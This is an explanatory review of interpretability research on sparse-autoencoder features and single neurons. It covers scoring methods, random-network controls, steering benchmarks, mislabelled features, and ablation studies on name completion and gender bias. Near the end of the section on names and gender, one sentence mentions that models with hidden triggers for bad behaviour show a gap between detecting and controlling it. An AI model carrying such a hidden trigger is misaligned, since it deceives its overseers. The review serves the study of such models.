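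The base64 score has the opposite fault of accepting too much, including hexadecimal codes, which use only digits and the letters A to F and have a feature of their own. A score of 0.38 therefore doesn't mean the base64 feature is poor, though this score can't show that the feature is good either. The team relied instead on the examples and the tokens the feature promotes, which look right. For Hebrew, some of the gap may come from a second feature that fires on the first half of split characters.

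Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that all four features are easy cases. They chose contexts that a short program can recognise. No such program exists for most features in the dictionary, and they give text about fantasy games as an example of a context that is harder to recognise.

### Scoring the rest of the dictionary

To find out how clear a typical feature is, Adam Jermyn, one of the team, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn looked at examples from 11 equal bands of activation, not only the strongest ones, then interpreted each feature or neuron and scored it out of 14. Up to 3 points were for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the strongly activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the promoted tokens and 3 for how specific it was.

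The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. A gap this large is unlikely to come from one rater's quirks, although a second rater from outside the team would have made the result more convincing. Jermyn's failure to find a meaning for a neuron also doesn't show that it has none, and later researchers have reinterpreted such low scores.

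The team then automated the process, as Cunningham and colleagues did with GPT-4, but used Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time. Claude first read 49 examples for each feature: ten from the top band of activation, 24 from the lower bands, five from random text, and ten that showed the tokens that most strongly activate the feature in other contexts. The last ten were included so that Claude could distinguish a feature for "the" in machine-learning papers from a feature for "the" in any text. Claude also saw the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most, and wrote a short description of the feature.

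In a new conversation, Claude received only the description and 60 fresh examples of nine tokens each. It predicted the feature's activation on all 540 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 9. The score was again a correlation between predicted and actual activations, but this time it used their ranks. Twenty of the examples again showed the tokens that most strongly activate the feature, but out of context, to penalise descriptions that are too broad.

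A second score measured how well the same description predicted a feature's effect on the output. Claude used the description to judge which of 100 tokens the feature would promote, where half were tokens it does promote and half were random. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Features also did much better than neurons on the first score.

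### One concept, several features

The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, has one feature for base64, which seems to fire on all base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three, and the dictionary with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Two of the three features are easy to tell apart, since one responds more to letters and the other to digits. The digit feature promotes digits as the next token much less, because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token. The string "Bq89mp" becomes "Bq", "89", "mp" and never "Bq", "8", "9", "mp". A single-digit token therefore shows that the next token will not be a digit, even in a random string.

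At first, the team saw no clear pattern in what the third feature fired on. One clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When the team decoded the feature's top examples, they found readable text. They found none in the top examples for the other two features. So the model distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data, a difference that is hard for a person to see without decoding it.

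Splitting makes it hard to say how many features a concept has. One of the larger dictionaries contains over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that smaller dictionaries summarise an ideal set of features, but they also consider that there may be no meaningful "correct number of features". Someone looking for a concept has to choose a level of detail and may need to combine several features to cover it.

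*A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) named a less orderly problem, absorption, and studied it using features for the first letters of words. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as perpendicular directions s and t, both of length 1. The activation on "short" is then s + t. A dictionary that contains both directions can rebuild it with two coefficients of 1, for a total feature activation of 2. The SAE can also turn its "short" feature to point along (s + t)/√2, which has length 1. A single coefficient of √2, about 1.41, then rebuilds the same activation without using the "starts with S" feature. This loses no information, because "short" always starts with S, and the sparsity penalty favours it because the total feature activation is lower.

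The first-letter feature now fires on "sand" and "seven" but not on "short". Someone who read only the texts on which it fires would see only words that start with S, and would conclude that it tracks the letter. The feature has perfect specificity but imperfect sensitivity, so finding the words it misses requires an independent list of S-words. The Arabic feature's failure to fire on "al-" may be an example of this, though Bricken and colleagues did not test for it. The same gap in a feature for harmful requests would be serious, because the feature could miss one common kind of request while looking reliable on all the others.

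### Scores for a model that has learned nothing

A feature's score should depend on what the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their transformer, trained an SAE on the shuffled model and scored its features. The score for promoted tokens fell to chance, and human ratings were lower than for the trained model. But when features were scored on Claude's predictions of their activations, the shuffled model's median feature scored higher than the trained model's.

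Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them very easy to describe and predict. When the team excluded single-token features, the trained model's features did better, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (a new title for their paper on randomly initialised transformers). In one version they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they used the weights from before the first training step. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the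 feature.

In the largest model, the AUROC for trained and random weights overlapped across layers. The overlap was not an artefact of a test that anything could pass. In a further control, each occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector, and the score fell nearly to chance. For Pythia-70M, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. (Heap and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as one where automated scores separated trained from random models. That is true of the score for promoted tokens, but the score for activations pointed the other way.)

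A random network can produce such features because text is already sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and the network gives each token the same starting vector every time. If an activation is a weighted sum of a few directions, c₁f₁ + c₂f₂, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives c₁(Wf₁) + c₂(Wf₂). This changes the directions but not the coefficients, which stay sparse. An SAE can recover them even though the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

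This undermines using a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found learned concepts. It also weakens the case for any single feature when the only evidence is the texts that activate it. Even a feature for Arabic script might conceivably appear in a random network, since the script is visible in the tokens themselves.

It does not undermine evidence from the output. In a random network, the matrices that turn activations into predictions are random too, so a feature that fires on Arabic would not be expected to make Arabic predictions more likely. Heap and colleagues leave open that SAEs find more in trained models, and one of their measures suggests that they do. In trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still fired on only one or a few.

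A related control leaves the language model unchanged and restricts the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, while keeping each feature direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and ordinary ones scored 0.90. In a test that edits facts, such as the country a city belongs to, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

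Training can still change these restricted directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with some learned direction, which is very large in 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. The version with completely fixed directions is a better test of random directions. It scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on the editing test, clearly worse than an ordinary SAE but much better than one would hope from random directions. With 73,728 features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and recommend that new SAEs be required to beat such baselines.

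### Detecting and steering named concepts

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by whether it helps with a task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with simpler methods on 500 concepts per layer in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the SAEs' own published descriptions on the website Neuronpedia, which should have given the dictionaries an advantage.

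For detection, GPT-4o mini wrote passages that contain each concept, and each method had to distinguish them from passages without it. Some of the negatives were made deliberately hard by using a related word in another sense. For steering, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a method gains nothing by making the model only repeat a word such as "coffee".

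The results for Gemma 2 2B, at layers 10 and 20, were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948, 0.946 | 0.297, 0.178 |
| Linear probe | 0.940, 0.946 | 0.095, 0.091 |
| Prompting | 0.910, 0.921 | 0.698, 0.731 |
| Counting words, without the model | 0.909, 0.931 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.924, 0.911 | 0.166, 0.132 |
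| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.735, 0.755 | 0.177, 0.151 |

(Prompting means asking the judge model whether the concept is present, or telling Gemma to include it.)

An SAE feature chosen by its description was much worse at detecting its concept than a difference of two averages. It was also worse than a classifier that counts words and has no access to Gemma's activations. Since a classifier can solve most of the benchmark from wording alone, the probe's score of 0.94 shows that the concepts are decodable but is weak evidence that Gemma tracks them. The probe was also among the worst methods for steering.

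Choosing the SAE feature with the same labelled examples that the other methods received raised the detection score from about 0.75 to about 0.92. So the SAEs usually contained a feature that fits the concept, but the published description had pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' poor results. The SAEs for the 2B model also came from its base version, whereas the benchmark used the version trained to follow instructions. Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering, and the steering scores fell slightly.

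### Coffee, coffins and better labels

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined published SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and showed how a feature's description can be wrong. In layer 29, a feature described as "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", and therefore also on "coffin". Steering confirmed this. Given a sentence about a funeral at which "five people lowered the", the model continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead, which expresses the same concept without the letters "coff". A feature described as about Morocco likewise fired on "morsel" and "morals".

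The word "coffee" is far more common than "coffin" in ordinary text, which probably explains the description. A specificity test like the one Bricken and colleagues ran on Arabic, with examples chosen to include other words that start with "coff-", would have exposed the error.

A different feature, in layer 18, does behave like a concept of coffee. It fires on "coffee", "espresso" and their equivalents in German and Japanese, but not on "ristretto" or "crema". When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. But the same layer has four other features whose descriptions mention coffee, and it is hard to tell from the descriptions how they differ. The team chose ten terms to suit each of the five features, and the intended feature responded most in only two cases. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire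 on the word "coffee" alone, but fired after "cup of", including in "cup of poison". Elsewhere, a feature described as being about climate change was active on 97 percent of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so the cases do not show how common such errors are. They argue that a method for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find. This is a reasonable warning against trusting a feature's description, but a wrong description is a weaker objection to the feature itself. The "coff" feature, for example, is consistent in what it responds to and what it does.

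Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, base their reply to AxBench on this distinction. They discarded the published feature descriptions and labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag, penalising both false alarms and misses. They filtered for features with a measurable effect on the output and kept the 50 best pairs. They then ran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B.

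On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, had in the original benchmark, but less well than prompting. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. This is perhaps the most encouraging result here for SAEs, because it suggests that a feature that really matches a topic in the input also tends to produce that topic in the output.

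The comparison with LoRA is loose, though, because the concepts were different. They were apparently also easier, since prompting did better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs that matched best, so they showed that a dictionary contains good features for some topics, but not that it contains one for any particular topic a user needs. They don't recommend the method for products, and describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They think it is useful in research for checking whether a label is right.

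The AxBench results support using the difference of means when a concept is known and has labelled examples. But an SAE needs no labelled examples, and one found a feature for base64 strings that contain readable text, which nobody would have thought to collect examples of.

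## Names and gender: whether a model uses the features found in it

A direct way to test whether a model uses a concept that can be read from its activations is to remove the concept's feature and see what changes. One researcher removed features for people's names from GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and the model still chose the right name in almost every test sentence. But when another team removed features for gender from Pythia-70M, a classifier that had relied mostly on gender began to rely on profession instead.

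### The name-completion task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. Their main measure was the logit difference:

Δ = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so "Mary" is e^Δ times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the average Δ was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3 percent of the sentences. Δ doesn't account for other words, which matter because the right name's average probability was only 49 percent.

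Activation patching is a way to find out where a model computes its answer. It copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose we run GPT-2 small on the original ("clean") sentence and save its activations. We then run it on a "corrupted" sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". During this second run, we replace one activation with the saved one, let the later layers compute as usual, and see how far the prediction moves back towards "Mary":

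recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), Δ averaged 3.55 on clean sentences and −3.55 on corrupted ones. A patch that raised Δ from −3.55 to 0 would have a recovery of 3.55 / 7.10, or 0.5.

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the clean run's original activation was necessary. The guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that an activation can pass one test and fail the other.

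Using a variant of patching, Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Those later heads, which the team called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the end of the sentence. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, it should do worse when both names are repeated, and the team found that it did. After an extra sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence mentioned John.

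Wang and colleagues then knocked out all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads that do not normally do this job took over. They suspect this results from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors having backups.

### Features for the right name

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, looked for SAE features that do the same job. Munigety first used patching, and the results agreed with the earlier work. Copying the output of a single name mover in layer 9 was enough to restore the whole logit difference (a recovery of 1.02). Yet this is one of the heads that Wang and colleagues had removed with little loss, so the patching result does not show that the model needs it.

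Munigety then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual stream at layer 9, using only the last token of 2,000 sentences from this task. For each of the 16 names in the sentences, the SAE had a feature with an average activation of 30 to 52 when that name was the right answer, and 0 to 7 when it was the wrong one. Because the name appears in the sentence in both cases, the feature represents something like "Mary is the answer" rather than "the text mentions Mary".

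*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar features in GPT-2 small, in dictionaries that also had features for sequences of numbers and dates. This suggests that such features don't appear only when an SAE sees a single kind of sentence. The features strongly raised the logit of a name from earlier in the text, and others in layer 10 lowered the logits of earlier tokens.

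To test whether the model uses the name features, Munigety subtracted them one at a time at the last token. In sentences where a name was the answer, removing its feature lowered Δ by about 0.7 on average, from 3.73. The right name went from about 42 times as probable as the wrong one to about 21 times. In the other sentences, removing the feature hardly changed Δ. Removal therefore has the expected effect, but most of the model's preference for the right name remains.

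Munigety then removed fifteen name features together. The average Δ fell from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still preferred the right name in 98 percent of sentences. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it.

The second test is weaker than it seems, because only roughly one of the fifteen features it removed was relevant to any given sentence. Each sentence has only one right name, and removing the feature for "Tom" has almost no effect on a sentence about Mary. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because with an average margin of 3.7, a loss of 0.7 will rarely reverse the order of the two names. A better test of necessity would remove every feature that carries the name "Mary" from sentences about Mary.

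Still, there are good reasons to expect the model to manage without one feature. Munigety removed it only at the last token, so heads in later layers could still copy the name from "Mary" itself, as the backup heads do. The features also cover only part of the activation. Munigety measured the fraction of variance explained,

1 − var(h − ĥ) / var(h)

where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction from a chosen set of features. The whole SAE explained 99.7 percent of the variance and the fifteen name features 31 percent. The missing 69 percent may contain more information about the name, which would help explain why ablation has such a small effect. But it may also describe the place, the object or the order of the names, so the figure alone doesn't show that the model stores the name elsewhere.

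### Selective features and new wording

Munigety found that ablating more selective features tended to lower Δ less. Selectivity was the ratio of a feature's average activation when its name was right to its average when the name was wrong. Across ten features, this ratio had a correlation of −0.56 with the drop in Δ after ablation. In another experiment, Munigety reworded the sentences to "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The features still fired almost as strongly, at 27 to 44, but removing one lowered Δ by only 0.42 on average.

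Three of the ten features show how much weight these findings can bear. The last three columns give the drop in Δ when Munigety removed the feature:

| Name | Selectivity ratio | Original wording, first experiment | Original wording, second experiment | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

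The negative correlation comes from the first experiment. In the second, the same three features have similar effects, so much of the correlation may be noise. A correlation of this size would also arise by chance about 9 percent of the time among ten pairs of unrelated numbers. The ratio is unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. A feature that averages 40 for the right name has a ratio of 400 if it averages 0.1 for the wrong one and 10 if it averages 4, though it separates the two cases well either way. The data support only the weaker claim that high selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect.

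The finding about new wording is more robust. All three features had less effect in the reworded sentences than in either experiment with the original wording. The size of the drop is uncertain because the average effect in the original wording was 0.67 in one experiment and 0.89 in the other. The cause is also unclear. The layer-9 head still had a recovery of 0.96, so the model seems to solve the reworded task in much the same way. Perhaps the SAE's directions fit the new activations less well because they were learned from a single sentence pattern.

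The dictionary worked less well on new names than on new wording. For eight names outside the training set, none of the ten features was the most active. Three other features were, and one of them was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Testing only the original names would have missed these more general features.

Munigety, an independent researcher working alone, ran this small experiment on one model and one task, using about twenty minutes of computing on an ordinary processor. The attention head results mostly replicate earlier work. The feature results are new and need to be repeated with an SAE trained on general text.

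In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used such an SAE on the same model and task, but looked for features that accompany mistakes. They counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote the right name, which it did in 79.7 percent of 300 sentences. One feature, whose published description refers to cryptographic keys, was on average 56 times as active in failures as in successes. It fired when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed in 42 of the 45 sentences with that object.

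Removing the feature lowered the number of correct answers from three to two, which suggests that the feature wasn't keeping the model from finding the right name. It was probably just responding to the word "keys", which caused the failures in some other way. Perhaps "gave the keys to" is often followed by "the", which counts as a failure here but doesn't affect the logit difference. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the search for features on five random sets of sentences, "keys" caused problems every time, but this feature ranked first only once.

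Cunningham and colleagues tested name features for sufficiency instead, in the larger Pythia-410M. They started from a sentence in which Alice gives Bob a snack, and a target sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". At each token, they changed a chosen set of SAE features from their strengths in the first sentence, c, to their strengths in the target sentence, c̄:

x′ = x + (c̄₁ − c₁)f₁ + (c̄₂ − c₂)f₂ + …

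They then measured how far the model's predictions still were from its predictions for the target sentence, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. An algorithm chose the order in which to patch the SAE features, and they repeated the procedure with PCA directions for comparison. They needed fewer SAE features than PCA directions to get equally close to the target, and the total change to the activations was smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

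A fairly small set of SAE features can therefore shift the prediction towards another name. But dictionaries trained with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstruct the activations less accurately, so they left a larger gap that patching more features couldn't close. The experiment also doesn't show that these features are necessary, since the model may have other ways to reach the answer.

### Gender in a profession classifier

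In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used ablation to correct a classifier that relied on the wrong concept. They built two sets of short professional biographies. The biased set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The balanced set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

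The team trained a linear classifier on the biased set to tell nurses from professors, using Pythia-70M's activations from the second-to-last layer, averaged over each biography. On the balanced set, the classifier got the profession right only 61.9 percent of the time, but its answers matched gender ("nurse" for women, "professor" for men) 87.4 percent of the time. Profession and gender fit the training data equally well, and the classifier had mostly learned gender.

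The team then looked for the SAE features that affected the classifier's answers. Removing each feature separately would have taken too long, so they estimated its effect from how quickly the classifier's error changed with the feature's strength. If a feature has a strength of 4 and each unit lowers the error by 0.1, removing it should raise the error by about 0.4. This rate can vary with the feature's strength, so the team averaged it over ten strengths between zero and the actual value.

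A person examined each of the remaining 67 features, looking at the texts that activated it and the tokens whose probabilities changed most without it. One feature fired on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. Another fired on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). The team kept the second and removed the first, along with 54 others that they judged irrelevant to profession. They did not need biographies of male nurses or female professors for this step.

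They repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 2B, removing 43 of 46 features. Each cell below gives the percentage for Pythia-70M and then for Gemma, on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9, 67.7 | 87.4, 81.9 | 24.4, 18.2 |
| Remove as many random features | 61.8, 67.3 | 87.5, 82.3 | 24.4, 18.0 |
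| Remove as many neurons | 75.5, 65.1 | 73.2, 84.3 | 41.5, 5.6 |
| Remove the features judged irrelevant | 88.5, 76.0 | 54.0, 51.5 | 76.0, 50.0 |
| Remove them and retrain the classifier | 93.1, 95.0 | 52.0, 52.4 | 89.0, 92.9 |
| Classify by similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3, 90.2 | 60.1, 50.1 | 67.7, 86.7 |
| Train on the balanced set | 93.0, 95.0 | 49.4, 50.6 | 91.9, 93.1 |

A classifier that ignores gender should match it about 50 percent of the time, so removing the features almost eliminated the bias in both models. The random control shows that not just any ablation of this size would do the same. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though the team used labels from the balanced set to choose them. The team needed those labels because almost none of the neurons made sense to a person. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters gave the most influential neurons in this task an average of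 36.0 for interpretability, compared with 81.5 for the most influential features.

Retraining is a demanding check because the team used the biased set, in which gender still predicts the answer perfectly. If the ablation had left much usable information about gender in the activations, the new classifier could have learned to rely on it again. For Gemma, retraining also repaired damage from the ablation, which had lowered accuracy on profession too. Before retraining, the much simpler keyword method did better on Gemma.

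The result is convincing evidence that the classifier used these features, but weaker evidence that Pythia itself does. The researchers added the classifier, and Pythia normally predicts tokens, not professions. The feature that promotes "husband" suggests that Pythia uses some of these features in its own predictions.

It is also unclear how much of a concept the features represent. A critique on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, repeated the Pythia experiment but removed only ten features, all from the token vectors that enter the first layer. At that point no information has moved between tokens, so the features can respond only to individual tokens such as "she". Removing them raised accuracy on profession to 85.6 percent, almost as high as after removing all 55. A classifier trained on the biographies with pronouns and titles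 deleted reached 93.7 percent, and 89.2 percent for the worst group.

One commenter on the post agreed that this baseline matched the method, and worried that the method might work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words. The commenter still saw an advantage in inspecting features, because it can reveal a bias nobody had noticed, whereas deleting the right words requires already knowing about the bias. This seems right, but the experiment didn't test it, because its designers had chosen the bias themselves.

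*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) comes closer to testing whether a model uses such features, though in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Removing SAE features reduced the model's gender and racial stereotypes about professions, but it remained just as good at recognising demographics from names. So the features that link a group to a profession seem to be at least partly separate from those that identify the group. Choosing which features to remove by their estimated effect on the output worked best for stereotypes about professions, while choosing them by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education.

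### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

"The model uses this feature" can mean that the behaviour disappears without the feature (it is necessary), that adding the feature produces the behaviour (it is sufficient), or only that the behaviour is weaker without the feature (it contributes).

Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model has two identical circuits and produces the right answer if either one works. Patching in one circuit restores the answer, but removing one changes nothing because the other still works. If the model needed both circuits, removing either would break the answer, but patching in only one would not restore it. So when patching or removing a circuit has no effect, the model may still use that circuit.

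By this standard, Munigety's name features are contributing features. The gender features that Marks and colleagues removed were necessary as a group for the classifier's bias, but the team did not show that any single feature was necessary. If only one were removed, others in the group might take its place.

Marks and colleagues also studied a group of features that comes close to being both necessary and sufficient. To continue "The athlete that the managers like", a model must choose "does" over "do" because the subject is "athlete". The team replaced everything in Pythia-70M outside a chosen set of components with its average value, ignoring the earliest layers. Fewer than 100 components preserved most of the model's preference for the right verb, whereas about 1,500 neurons preserved only half. Removing a few of the components eliminated the preference. However, the sets included error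 terms, which capture whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Without the error terms for the residual stream, performance dropped sharply, so the named features alone were not sufficient.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several tests for this reason. Evidence that a circuit explains a behaviour is strong only if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects carry over to new examples. None of the experiments on names or gender meets all four conditions.

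How much of this evidence is needed depends on the purpose. A feature that fires reliably may be enough for monitoring a model. Munigety's features still had an AUROC of 1.00 in the reworded sentences, even though removing them had much less effect there. This test was easy, because the negative examples did not contain the name and a text search would have done as well. Removing a feature prevents a behaviour only if the feature is necessary for it and the backup routes are removed too. Models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour show a similar gap between detection and control.

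## Single neurons in models from 2023 to 2026

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed too hard to read. Marks and colleagues found that almost none of the neurons behind their profession classifier made sense to a person, and the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In 2026, teams with newer models and better tools reported that most neurons have a describable function. These findings come from different models and tests, so they contradict each other less than they seem to.

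### The best neuron for a concept

Sparse probing starts from a concept and looks for the fewest neurons that can predict it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied it to the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every neuron in a layer, while a k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons, so with k = 1 it is a threshold on one neuron's activation. To choose the neurons, they first discarded those whose average activation differed little between examples with and without the concept. They then trained a probe on the rest, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this as they reduced k from 256 to 1.

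They did this for more than 100 concepts, including languages, parts of speech, compound words and people's occupations, and scored each probe by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged examples that have the concept, and recall is the share of examples with the concept that the probe flags.

Single neurons were good indicators of a text's general context. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages. Other neurons fire on French or on US patent documents. Setting a French neuron in Pythia-70M to zero raised the model's loss on French text by 8 percent and left its loss on other text almost unchanged. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same experiment raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 percent. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about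 12,000 in Pythia-70M, so it probably has others with a similar function.

Compound words gave the opposite result. For each of 21 compounds, such as "social security", the team found many neurons that fired on the compound but not on other pairs containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of Pythia-70M responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who read only those would have thought the neuron was very specific.

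Nevertheless, adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the team observed. Each neuron also fires on other phrases, but few other phrases activate all three strongly. This is good evidence that real language models use superposition, at least for short phrases in early layers.

A high F1 can be misleading when the negative examples are chosen at random. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. For example, suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 title tokens and 1,100 heading tokens, and the text contains ten million tokens outside titles. If 1,000 of those are chosen at random as negative examples, they will usually include no headings, so the neuron's precision will look perfect.

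Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average. This trend was clear for programming languages and facts about people, but the number of neurons hardly changed with model size for parts of speech and compound words. For some very simple properties of text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that large models split some concepts. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need several neurons in the large model.

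### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They had GPT-4 write the descriptions, using the same kind of automated interpretation that Cunningham and colleagues later applied to SAE features. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 descriptions (about 0.3 percent) scored at least 0.8. Scores were worse for larger models.

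*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron fires on all the texts that fit its description and on no others, and whether the neuron affects the output as the description implies. The descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident still had high error rates and little causal support, which makes even the good scores doubtful.

A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning or that the description is poor. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and that asking it for counterexamples and then revising the descriptions raised the scores. The descriptions also covered only what makes a neuron fire, not how it affects the model's output. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the texts that activate it would not show which.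 Gurnee and colleagues found that some neurons that fire at the end of sentences make most capitalised tokens more likely and most lowercase ones less likely.

*Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in another model, and most of these had clear meanings.

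### Neurons with two signs

Most of the 2026 work concerns models whose neurons have an extra part, the gate. In Pythia, a neuron computes one dot product with the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function that never falls much below zero. In Llama and Qwen models, a neuron computes two dot products and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the rescaled residual stream, and g and u are vectors the model learned for this neuron. The neuron then adds a·w to the stream, where w is a third learned vector. Engineers call this design SwiGLU. SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative, so the first factor works as a gate.

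If g·x is 3 and u·x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u·x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. If g·x is −3, the gate is nearly shut, and the activation is only about −0.3 when u·x is 2 and 0.3 when u·x is −2. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active with either sign. A positive activation adds a multiple of w, and a negative one adds a multiple of −w, which pushes the model's prediction the opposite way. Different texts can trigger the two signs, so a single description would mix two functions, and researchers now describe each sign, or pole, separately.

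*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared the directions that neurons in 12 models read with the directions they write. The median cosine similarity between the two was positive in early layers, where neurons tend to strengthen what they detect, and negative in the last layers, where they tend to reduce it.

### The estimate of 90 percent

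*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who had started the GPT-2 project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Roughly 90 percent of its neuron poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. By the most generous measure in the OpenAI project, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable.

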